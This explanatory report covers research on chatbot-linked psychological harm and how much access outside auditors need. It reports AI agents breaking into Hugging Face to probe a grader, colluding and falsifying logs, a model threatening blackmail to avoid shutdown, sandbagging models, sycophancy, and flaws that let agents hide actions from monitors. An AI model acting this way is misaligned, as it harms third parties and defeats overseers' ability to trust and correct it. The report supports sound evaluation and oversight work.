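For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues collected the chat logs of 19 people who said they had suffered psychological harm, or whose families said so. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Some participants answered an online survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people harmed by chatbots.

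The researchers defined 28 kinds of message, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and had one of Google's Gemini models label every message. When they checked 560 messages themselves, the model's labels matched their judgments 77.9% of the time. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic.

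After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within its next few messages. Conversations also continued more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Romantic messages may keep people talking, or people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to turn romantic.

Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often chatbots encouraged violent thoughts, 17% in one place and a third in another. Gemini's labels for violent thoughts were also unreliable. The researchers read all 133 messages it had flagged as violent and confirmed only 82.

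OpenAI and Google gave the team free use of their models, and OpenAI also made a gift, but the conversations came from users, so neither company could have withheld them. The main bias is in who took part. The researchers excluded logs that showed no delusions, so they cannot say how often long conversations lead to delusions. They also had no comparison group of unharmed heavy users, whose chatbots may flatter them just as often. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of borderline cases as well as harmful ones, which would help fill this gap.

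Researchers who want more ordinary conversations can use WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT. According to epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026), a summary for doctors of a study in *JAMA Network Open*, McBain and colleagues ran an automatic classifier on 620,699 of these conversations. They found that 0.21% involved real people seeking help with a psychological problem, while 4.90%, 23 times as many, had any mental health content. Two companies using different definitions could therefore publish very different figures for the same behaviour without either making a mistake.

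The higher figure may also be wrong. On 370 conversations that people had labelled, the classifier wrongly flagged about 5% of those unrelated to mental health. At that error rate, it would flag about 31,000 conversations in the full collection even if none concerned mental health. It actually flagged about 30,400, or 4.90%. Either the classifier did better on the full collection than on the test sample, or many of the conversations it flagged were false alarms.

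Other laboratories can at least repeat this count on the same conversations, which they cannot do with OpenAI's estimates. But WildChat contains only conversations that users agreed to make public. Someone who hides her distress from her family, as Sophie Rottenberg did, is unlikely to publish what she tells a chatbot.

### Counting cases in clinics and surveys

Clinical records can show whether a chatbot user became ill, which chat logs rarely do. Researchers in Denmark searched nearly 11 million notes from the health records of almost 54,000 psychiatric patients in one region for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that they found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened their mental illness, most often through delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. The researchers also found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots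 constructively, such as for company or to learn about their condition.

Like Selikoff, who used union rolls, the researchers needed the region's records but not the company's. They could not turn the 38 cases into a rate, because staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots. The search would also have missed a note that mentioned only Gemini or Replika. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, told Healthcare in Europe that notes mentioning chatbots became more common over time partly because staff had probably become more aware of the technology. He believes the study found only a small fraction of the cases.

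Clinicians could make these records more useful by asking patients about chatbot use as they ask about alcohol. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a report on a single patient, suggests asking which models patients use, how often and for what purpose. If clinicians asked every patient these questions, researchers could compare users with non-users.

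Surveys can reach people who never see a psychiatrist. For Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, the blog's author asked readers whether they or anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis, in which people appear to lose touch with reality after talking to chatbots too much. To avoid attracting people with a story to tell, the author did not announce the topic beforehand. The estimate was worked out from 4,156 responses:

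1. "Close" meant family, co-workers and the 100 closest friends. The author assumed that this came to 150 people per respondent, or 623,400 in total.
2. Respondents reported 77 cases, or about one in 8,000 people.
3. Chatbots had been popular for about a year, so the author treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to one in 10,000.
4. Of 60 cases described clearly enough to classify, six involved people with no known history or risk factors who had become fully psychotic. Counting only such cases gives one in 100,000.

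To check the method, the author used it to estimate how many people have an identical twin or are called Michael. The estimates were close to the known rates (0.3% against 0.4% for twins, and 1.2% against 1.3% for Michaels). This supports the assumption that each respondent knows 150 people, but respondents are more likely to know a colleague's name than whether he is psychotic. If they would notice psychosis in only 50 of their 150 contacts, the true rate would be about one in 2,700.

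The stricter estimate is based on six cases, so few that the expected number could plausibly be anywhere from about two to 13. The blog's readers are also richer, more educated and more interested in AI than most people, and they judged for themselves whether a friend's illness was related to AI. The author offers the result only as an order-of-magnitude estimate. It can't be checked against OpenAI's estimate of users with signs of psychosis or mania, because OpenAI counted those signs whatever their cause.

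### Trials and sudden changes

Researchers can find out what would have happened without a chatbot by randomly assigning people to use one or not. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a trial in which people either chatted with Replika, a companion chatbot, or did a task without AI. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same trial, in which 183 participants either chatted with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships.

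*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports another trial, in which people who already used AI gave it up, one group for 14 days and a control group for one day. Loneliness fell more in the 14-day group (β = −0.099, p = 0.028). If abstaining had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about three times in 100. The two trials do not necessarily conflict, because people who have made AI part of their lives may respond differently from people told to start using a companion, and the abstainers also gave up AI for work and entertainment.

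Trials of this size cannot detect rare harms. Even if all 183 people in the Replika trial had used the chatbot, they would have contributed a total of only about ten and a half years of use. At a rate of one case of psychosis a year per 10,000 users, about 1,000 such trials would be needed to expect a single case. A trial large enough to detect the harm would also be hard to justify ethically, because it would expose people to a suspected cause of psychosis.

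Short trials may also mislead about harms that build up slowly. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, point out that people who stop using a language-learning app for a week will still speak the language, which doesn't mean the app taught them nothing. Long-term smokers who quit for two weeks may feel worse, although quitting is good for them. A trial in which people give up a chatbot for two weeks could likewise understate the effect of years of use, or make a harmful habit look beneficial.

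A sudden model change or outage could serve as a natural experiment, because it alters what users experience at a moment that has nothing to do with their health. Researchers would compare the change in users' health with the change among similar people who were unaffected:

effect = (users after − users before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose emergency psychiatric visits rise from 50 to 58 per 100,000 among ChatGPT users after an update, and from 40 to 43 among other people. The update's estimated effect is 5 extra visits per 100,000 (8 − 3), assuming both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Researchers have similarly compared colleges that got Facebook earlier and later to study its effects on mental health. An outage of a few hours could reveal only immediate effects, such as more calls to crisis lines.

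OpenAI made two changes in April 2025 that might be suitable. It released an update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and it introduced memory across conversations. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) examined 185 reports of harm, most of them involving ChatGPT, and found that the harm had most often begun between April and September 2025. The paper warns that this may only reflect growing use. Because both changes came in the same month, the timing also could not show which one was responsible.

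In August, OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, and some users described this as losing a friend. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) compiles 30 events in which a company's decision disrupted people's relationships with AI companions, and analyses how users responded on several platforms. The removal of GPT-4o was close to a natural experiment, but users' grief over a lost companion does not amount to a diagnosis. The removal was also incomplete, because the backlash led OpenAI to temporarily restore GPT-4o for paying users, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). Paying users may differ from other users in many ways.

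*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used a similar method to compare the Reddit posts of people who used AI companions with those of several control groups. The companion users began posting 33% more often relative to one control group, but their posting did not change significantly relative to another. The choice of control group can therefore determine whether a study finds an effect.

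Nobody appears to have published a study linking a chatbot update or outage to hospital visits or deaths. Outsiders could attempt one with health records, but they would need to know when the update or outage happened and which patients used the product, and they often know neither.

### Recording AI use in hospitals

Hospitals could keep their own records of the AI systems they use. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common format called MedLog, which creates a record each time a medical AI model runs. Each record has nine fields: a header with the time and other technical details, the model and its version, the user, the patient or other subject, the inputs, the model's intermediate steps, its output, what happened to the patient, and any feedback.

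The team tried MedLog in Switzerland, Vietnam and two US cities, and collected more than three million records. Doctors at an intensive care unit in Bern had complained that a system for predicting organ failure raised too many alarms just after patients arrived. The records showed that 16.5% of alarms came in the first hour, and the hospital stopped sending those alarms to doctors.

Researchers also used the records to find a fault that staff could not have seen at the bedside. The system's risk estimate fell when a patient had gone many hours without a laboratory test, even if the patient was about to deteriorate. They could find it because the hospital had both the predictions and the outcomes, whereas no single organisation has both the conversations and the diagnoses of people who use consumer chatbots.

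MedLog could in principle record the use of a chatbot that a hospital offers its patients, but the pilots covered tools for prediction and reporting. No hospital system can log what a patient types into ChatGPT at home. To study home use, researchers would have to rely on what patients report, data from their phones or donated conversations.

### Less evidence when companies withhold data

In *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (*Science*, 2025), Orben and Matias argue that evidence about digital products will keep arriving too late unless the way researchers gather it changes. They begin with Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2017. A London coroner's inquest attributed her death to depression and harmful online content. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* adds that her father had her phone, but technology companies took years to give the coroner data about her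 last months.

The University of Cambridge, where Orben works, describes the cycle that she and Matias want to break. Companies leave much of the research on their products' safety to independent scientists, who lack the data and money to show cause and effect in time. Without that evidence governments struggle to regulate, so companies have little reason to pay for the research. Orben and Matias propose three changes:

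- Public registries would collect people's reports of harm, as environmental toxicologists already collect reports of polluted waterways. Existing records, such as those of deaths, could also note whether AI was involved.
- An independent list would rank possible harms to guide research and encourage safer designs. The model is a system in which an independent body ranks chemical products by their potential for harm.
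- If a company obstructs independent research and does not disclose its own safety tests, researchers and policymakers would need less evidence before they start testing remedies.

The last proposal would penalize secrecy, which gained the vinyl chloride manufacturers time. Under Orben and Matias's rule, a chatbot company that refused to share usage data could face trials of a remedy justified only by donated logs and clinical cases. Panels of experts, affected people or other members of the public could decide how much evidence was enough.

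One objection is that a lower standard will produce more false alarms. After a widely reported death, for example, a registry could fill with similar claims. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) warns that policies based on overstated evidence can cause harm and weaken trust in science. The paper is about social media and does not address this proposal. It compares three prominent US reports on social media and teenagers' mental health. Less than 1% of the sources overlapped, and the recommendations ranged from stricter age limits to caution about such limits. A panel working quickly on a newer technology could easily be less reliable.

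In Nature's *The fight to keep big tech in check*, Orben makes clear that the lower standard applies only to testing remedies, and she admits that researchers lack the evidence to call social media the main cause of children's worsening mental health. Consumer Reports explains that an entry on the ranked list would be a possible harm, not a confirmed one, and could move down or off the list as evidence came in. It expects the list to make people less likely to draw conclusions from a single study.

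This answer works well for low-risk, reversible measures. A trial of reminders to take a break, for example, would do little damage even if the reminders proved useless. The answer is weaker for a measure such as removing an AI companion's personality, because the reaction to the loss of GPT-4o suggests that some users would suffer. Many remedies would also require changes inside the product, so the company would have to cooperate or be compelled by law.

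### What still needs the developer's records

| Question | Best outside source | What the developer's records would add |
|---|---|---|
| What happens in harmful conversations? | Donated logs | Similar conversations that did no harm |
| Are chatbot users more likely to become ill? | Clinical records, if staff ask about chatbots | How much people used the chatbot and what they discussed |
| Does using a chatbot change loneliness within weeks? | Randomised trials | Use over years and among far more people |
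| Did an update make people ill? | Health records before and after it | Who received the update, and when |
| How many users receive harmful replies? | No reliable source | Enough conversations to estimate the number |

Outsiders could combine these methods by asking 200 patients with a first episode of psychosis, and 200 similar people without one, to donate their chat logs from the previous year. If chatbots had endorsed delusions in far more of the patients' logs, and had done so before the first symptoms, this would be much stronger evidence of harm than the 19 logs that Moore and colleagues studied. Starting with people who are already ill also keeps the study small. At a rate of one case per 10,000 users a year, researchers would otherwise have to follow two million users for a year to find 200 cases.

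Such a study would need the consent of the patients and their hospital but not the developer's. Some patients would refuse, and others would have deleted their conversations, possibly including the worst ones. Outsiders could still run the study, so Premise 3 is too strong if it means that they cannot link chatbots to illness. But even with a convincing link, a health ministry would not know whether ten thousand people or ten million had been having such conversations.

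## How much more deeper access reveals

People who argue for access rights assume that outsiders miss some AI hazards because they lack access. Researchers can test this by giving auditors different amounts of access to the same models and comparing what they find. In the experiments so far, the researchers planted the faults themselves or already knew the right answers, so they could tell when an auditor was wrong.

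### Searching for a planted fault

In 2025, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues ran an "auditing game", in which teams searched a language model for a goal that its trainers had hidden in it. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the model's weights and training data found the goal, but the team limited to an API did not.

This is direct evidence that deeper access helps, but the successful team had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show which of them it needed. The API team may also have been less skilled or less lucky. And the game included no harmless models, so it could not show how often auditors with deep access would raise a false alarm.

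A later game did include decoys. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could catch a model that sandbags, or conceals its abilities during a test. One team made five versions of Meta's Llama 3.3. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were the decoys, harmless models with odd habits such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people had to find the two sandbagging models.

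The second team first had 160 person-hours, about a working week for four people. It could read the models' answers, try different prompts and apply probes, which are small programs trained to recognise deception from a model's internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly: it missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three harmless models as sandbaggers. The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but classified only two of the five models correctly, when random guessing would average 2.5.

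The models' outputs had misled the team. The sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like genuine mistakes. The harmless models had odd habits that looked suspicious. The probes gave better evidence than the outputs, but these habits also made the probes' results less reliable.

Training was much more useful for measuring the models' abilities than for identifying the sandbaggers. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored both sandbaggers to full performance. Some harmless models also improved, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. But an evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack mainly needs to measure its full ability, which doesn't require knowing whether it was sandbagging.

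Even this result may be too optimistic. Taylor and colleagues caution that training may recover an ability hidden behind a password more easily than one that a model conceals as part of its own plan. The training example also had to come from the same kind of test, so an evaluator might need a correct answer about a weapon before using this method to measure a model's knowledge of it.

### Trading access for queries and computing power

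Goyal and colleagues varied the auditor's access, number of queries and computing power. They trained probes to act as the auditor in three tasks, using probe size to represent computing power, and ran each combination 64 times.

In the first task, the probe had to estimate how unfairly a model treated two groups of people:

unfairness = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

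The researchers trained 1,650 small models with different amounts of unfairness and measured the average error of the probe's estimates. Using more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was fairly large. Using a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, but giving the probe access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because unfairness, as defined here, is a difference between outputs, so an auditor mainly needs enough outputs.

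In the second task, the developer sometimes cheated by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to be similar but to give the opposite result. A factory could do the same by handing an inspector a bottle of water from a cleaner river.

The researchers scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the model's final prediction scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries. Adding the raw score behind the prediction raised the average by 0.08. The internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. Probes therefore needed deeper access to beat guessing, but even with all of it they averaged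 only about 0.69.

The third task was to detect lies told by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers used existing transcripts in which hidden instructions had told a model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question that it otherwise answered correctly. The probe saw the question and the reply, but not the instructions. It scored as follows on average:

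| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The layer nearest the output provided nearly all the benefit of internal access. It added 0.13 to the score on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe 25 times as large improved the score by at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 transcripts.

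An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access did almost as well as one with 100 transcripts and access to a single internal layer. For Mistral, one of the four models, this thirtyfold increase in data could make up for the missing layer completely. In the manipulation task, however, no number of queries could replace the missing access.

A company and an auditor could use such results when they negotiate. A company that refuses to show the inside of a model could offer free queries instead. An auditor looking for discrimination should probably accept, but one who suspects the company is swapping the answers should not.

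The lie detectors did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on other kinds. On one of these, in which a model under pressure chose a different answer from its usual one, the score for Llama was 0.49. Training on more transcripts of the familiar kind often made the probes slightly worse at detecting the other kinds. A probe trained on lies that a model was instructed to tell might therefore miss lies told without instruction, which are a greater concern for safety.

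The first two tasks also differ greatly from testing a frontier model. They used tiny models that each took five numbers as input, and the probes learned from more than a thousand similar models, which no auditor of a frontier developer would have. None of the three tasks let the auditor train the model further or read its training data, two of the kinds of access that the more successful auditors in the two games had.

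### The argument that black-box access is insufficient

The debate about how much access auditors need predates these experiments. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated in 2024, when outside auditors of the leading closed models still worked mostly with black-box access.

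They objected that auditors with such access may miss failures with unusual triggers and cannot tell a model's own behavior from the effects of its filters. They added that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers without fixing the underlying fault.

White-box access allows a more systematic search. An auditor can calculate the model's gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output, and use them to move step by step towards a prompt that causes a failure. Andy Zou's team used this method to find the nonsense strings that made chatbots comply with harmful requests.

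Even limited internal access can get around the detection limit of ordinary queries. Charnock and colleagues point out that an auditor who can see a model's probabilities can estimate its behaviour directly instead of collecting samples. Suppose a harmful answer is 20 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of one half. The probability of the whole answer is

(1/2)²⁰ ≈ 1 in 1 million

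Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a particular harmful answer to a prompt. An auditor who could only sample answers would need about three million attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If she could see the probabilities the model assigns to each token, she could calculate the answer's chance without sampling. But she would need to know the prompt and the exact wording in advance, and a model can word the same harmful advice in many ways.

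Developers can give auditors deeper access without handing over the model's weights. Casper and colleagues describe what they call "de facto white-box access", in which auditors can run any analysis they like through an interface but cannot copy the model. They also want every audit to state what access the auditors had, because readers cannot otherwise judge what it means when auditors find no problems.

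The experiments since 2024 support much of the argument that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Black-box tests failed to detect swapped answers, and they misled auditors who were looking for sandbagging. But auditors in the sandbagging game still misjudged most of the models when they had white-box access, so that access was also insufficient with the methods available.

### What evaluators receive

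According to two accounts from January 2026, outside evaluators were far from having such access. Brundage and colleagues report that most had only the same access as ordinary users. A few could test models before release, but rarely more than a few weeks ahead. They seldom if ever received training data, internal activity or even basic documentation of how the developer had trained the model.

The deepest access that Brundage and colleagues knew of was still through an API. It included some unpublished documents, the chain of thought, versions of a model not trained to refuse harmful requests, and one interview with a staff member. Some companies shared only fixed examples of the chain of thought, so evaluators could not see the reasoning behind the model's answers to their own questions.

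Access to the chain of thought may also become less useful. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' reasoning. It warns that competition may push developers towards designs that no longer reason in readable text.

Companies sometimes offered assurances instead of evidence. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI told the evaluator METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. METR could not check this without seeing those results, much as US officials in 1973 could not tell what the vinyl chloride manufacturers had left out.

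Evaluators were also short of time. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas a European code of practice describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. Technical problems take up some of that time. Brundage and colleagues mention developers that updated a model during a test, or that substituted a weaker version without telling the evaluators when servers were busy.

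Several of Brundage's co-authors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. They know these problems first-hand, but their organisations would also benefit from deeper access. Companies have since promised more access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators after the year's incidents.

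### Shortages of method, staff and computing

The main reservation about these promises is that an evaluator with complete access can still run a poor experiment. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) sums it up.

In 2025 Anthropic gave models access to the emails of a fictional user who planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes how the researchers deliberately removed the model's other options. If it tried to email the chief executive, for instance, they added a line to its instructions saying that he was on a plane. The test showed that the model could resort to blackmail in this situation, but not how likely it was to do so in ordinary use. Anthropic already had full access to Claude, so more access would not have solved this problem.

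AISI criticised many such tests in July 2025 for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions. It compared them to studies from the 1970s in which excited researchers overinterpreted chimpanzees' use of sign language. Aengus Lynch, who led the blackmail study, told Transformer that a shocking demonstration was a good way to teach people about the risks. That is a reasonable purpose, but researchers cannot estimate how common the behaviour is from a demonstration designed to shock.

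Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking of a safety test, as of any other experiment, what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. Those claims are often limited. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results mean much outside the settings where evaluators tested the model. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) object that fixed question sets, internal demonstrations and short tests reveal little about how a system performs in the real world.

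AI agents make the problem worse. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many existing methods don't suit systems that act on their own over long periods. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results vary for more reasons as testers move from a single model to a whole system and then to several agents working together.

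Outside organisations also have too few people to give every frontier developer the most thorough kind of audit. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. They put METR's staff at roughly 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20. AISI is much larger, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

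Outside evaluators also have only a fraction of the developers' computing power. Good test material can be expensive too, as EquiStamp found with its cybersecurity test.

These shortages are a reason to doubt that access would be enough, but access still matters. Outsiders can develop methods without a developer's permission, as researchers did with open-weight models in the sandbagging game and lie detector studies. Funders can pay for more staff and computing power. But even skilled, well-funded outsiders cannot apply those methods to a closed model if its developer refuses.

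An access right would therefore have to specify how many queries an auditor may send, as well as what the auditor may see. An auditor who could inspect every layer of a hiring model but send it only ten queries would learn little about discrimination. A right to send enough queries would be more useful for detecting discrimination and would expose fewer trade secrets.

### The least access for each hazard

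The table lists the lowest level of access at which researchers have detected each kind of hazard. Where nobody has compared levels of access, it lists the lowest level that would provide the necessary evidence.

| Hazard | Least access | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination in a model's decisions | Black-box, with many queries | Test cases must resemble real ones |
| False claims about completed actions | Black-box | The tester must know which actions were possible |
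| Developer swaps the model's answers | Grey-box: the raw score behind each answer | Detection was still unreliable, even in tiny models |
| Lies told by a model | Black-box for some models; one internal layer works better for most | Probes often miss unfamiliar kinds of lie |
| Very rare harmful answer to a known prompt | Grey-box: token probabilities | The tester must also know the wording |
| Concealed abilities | Permission to train the model further | Needs a correct example, and does not prove concealment |
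| Hidden goals | Weights and training data together | Based on one game, which did not test them separately |
| Illegal or dangerous training data | Outside-the-box: the training data | Does not show what the model learned |
| Break-ins during internal tests | Outside-the-box: activity logs, unless a victim notices | Staff must recognise the activity as a break-in |
| Emotional dependence across a population | Usage data, combined with surveys or health records | A link may not be causal |

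## Access that developers grant by contract

Access by invitation is access under an agreement that lets the developer decide whom to admit, what they may examine and how long they may stay. It can give evaluators records of what models did before release, which is the evidence outsiders most lack. The investigation that OpenAI allowed after its agents broke into Hugging Face is one test of how valuable this access is.

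### Six days at OpenAI

The team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. The team and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had encouraged them to misbehave.

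The agreement left out how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. It also left out whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone else, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and what the company planned to change.

OpenAI at first invited the team for two days, from 29 to 31 July, and supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice in August, and on the third visit it gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board. The researchers used the larger set to correct at least one important mistake, which a two-day investigation could have left in place. They had assumed that "PHASEONE", a term that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage of some project, but it was the name of an agent that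 had coordinated much of the work.

The researchers could not query the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, so its own researchers could not use it either. The team could read what these agents had done but could not rerun them to test an explanation. It also had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching the company's systems itself.

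OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the team paraphrased some of the others. According to METR, any other redactions important to the conclusions are disclosed in the report.

### What the investigators learned

Hugging Face's own records showed what the intruder had done on its machines, but not why. The transcripts contained the agents' chains of thought, which explained much of the motive. Many of the agents had received a hacking task impossible to complete as instructed, because the test's creators had included some targets by mistake. While looking for a way to cheat, they found they could leave each other messages on a server meant for installing software. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files,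 and roughly 700 joined the attack.

The agents had already worked out how to produce the secret code that would count as proof of success. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code they had not obtained in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, but OpenAI had not set up such a check. Their reasoning also showed that they knew the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

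In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents falsified part of the record, making it appear they had run one command when they had run another. Every case the team found was a small, obvious experiment. These cases still matter because the transcripts were the team's main evidence, and a skilful forgery would be harder to notice.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for the three investigators to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI. METR found that the model made errors a careful person would have avoided and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the team could not rule out that the model had misled them.

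The team could at least test whether the data were complete. It picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. From this sample, the team estimated that the agents in its collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The scale of the activity is therefore better established than the accounts of what individual agents did, which the team often could not check by hand.

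A second exercise found a hazard that no public evidence had revealed. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to examine the software OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. Between 21 July and 11 August they found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. These two exercises are good evidence that invited evaluators can detect hazards no one could find by querying a product.

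### From confidentiality agreements to embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators had worked under contract with developers for years, usually on narrower tasks. OpenAI published parts of its standard terms in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Under those terms, the evaluator's work and even the terms themselves were confidential, and the evaluator needed OpenAI's written approval to publish. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the results. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers let METR test their most capable internal models, then approved which non-public information it could disclose.

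In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with employee-like access. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, soon replied with conditions. It said evaluators should have the same access to systems, data and tools as the company's own assessors, and should be able to reach the company's board, publish their results and work without fear of retaliation.

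GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Charnock, Casper and others, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months. These would cover how a company monitors its agents, what it permits them to do, and how far its models behave as their developers intend (alignment).

Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Reuters reports that the parties had not yet settled what evaluators could see or how they would report it. By mid-October Anthropic had also agreed to give a six-person METR team employee-level access. In comments published by Global Security Mag, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed the step but doubted that six people could audit a frontier developer. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. The Hugging Face investigators'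 trouble with a single incident supports his concern.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a different task:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. It will look at training, tests and use inside the company.
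- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December, on the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Its staff will have access to a handful of models, at least one of which is internal.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. A second assessment, of the company's monitoring, depends on agreement about its scope.
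- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will analyse them during training. It will publish some findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

According to the announcement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI will share source code, training data, monitoring systems and model versions saved during training, depending on what each assessment needs. This is much more than API access, but Transluce states that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones reports a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's task is narrower than METR had proposed. Zvi Mowshowitz points out on his blog, thezvi, that none of the four organizations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

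Transluce will take no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide equipment and workspace. METR also refused payment for the Hugging Face investigation but accepted API credits. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says payment never depends on the results.

Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the company to invite it back. METR acknowledges that its work relies on good relationships with developers. It knew that the Hugging Face report might discourage them from inviting investigators after future incidents, and says this affected its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

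### Talking to employees

The Hugging Face investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Apollo Research may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They cannot publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, but they may say if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

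These rules keep rumours out of a report, but they could also discourage whistleblowers. The Volkswagen employee who told California officials about the company's software disobeyed instructions. An OpenAI employee not on the approved list would know that the company would hear about the conversation.

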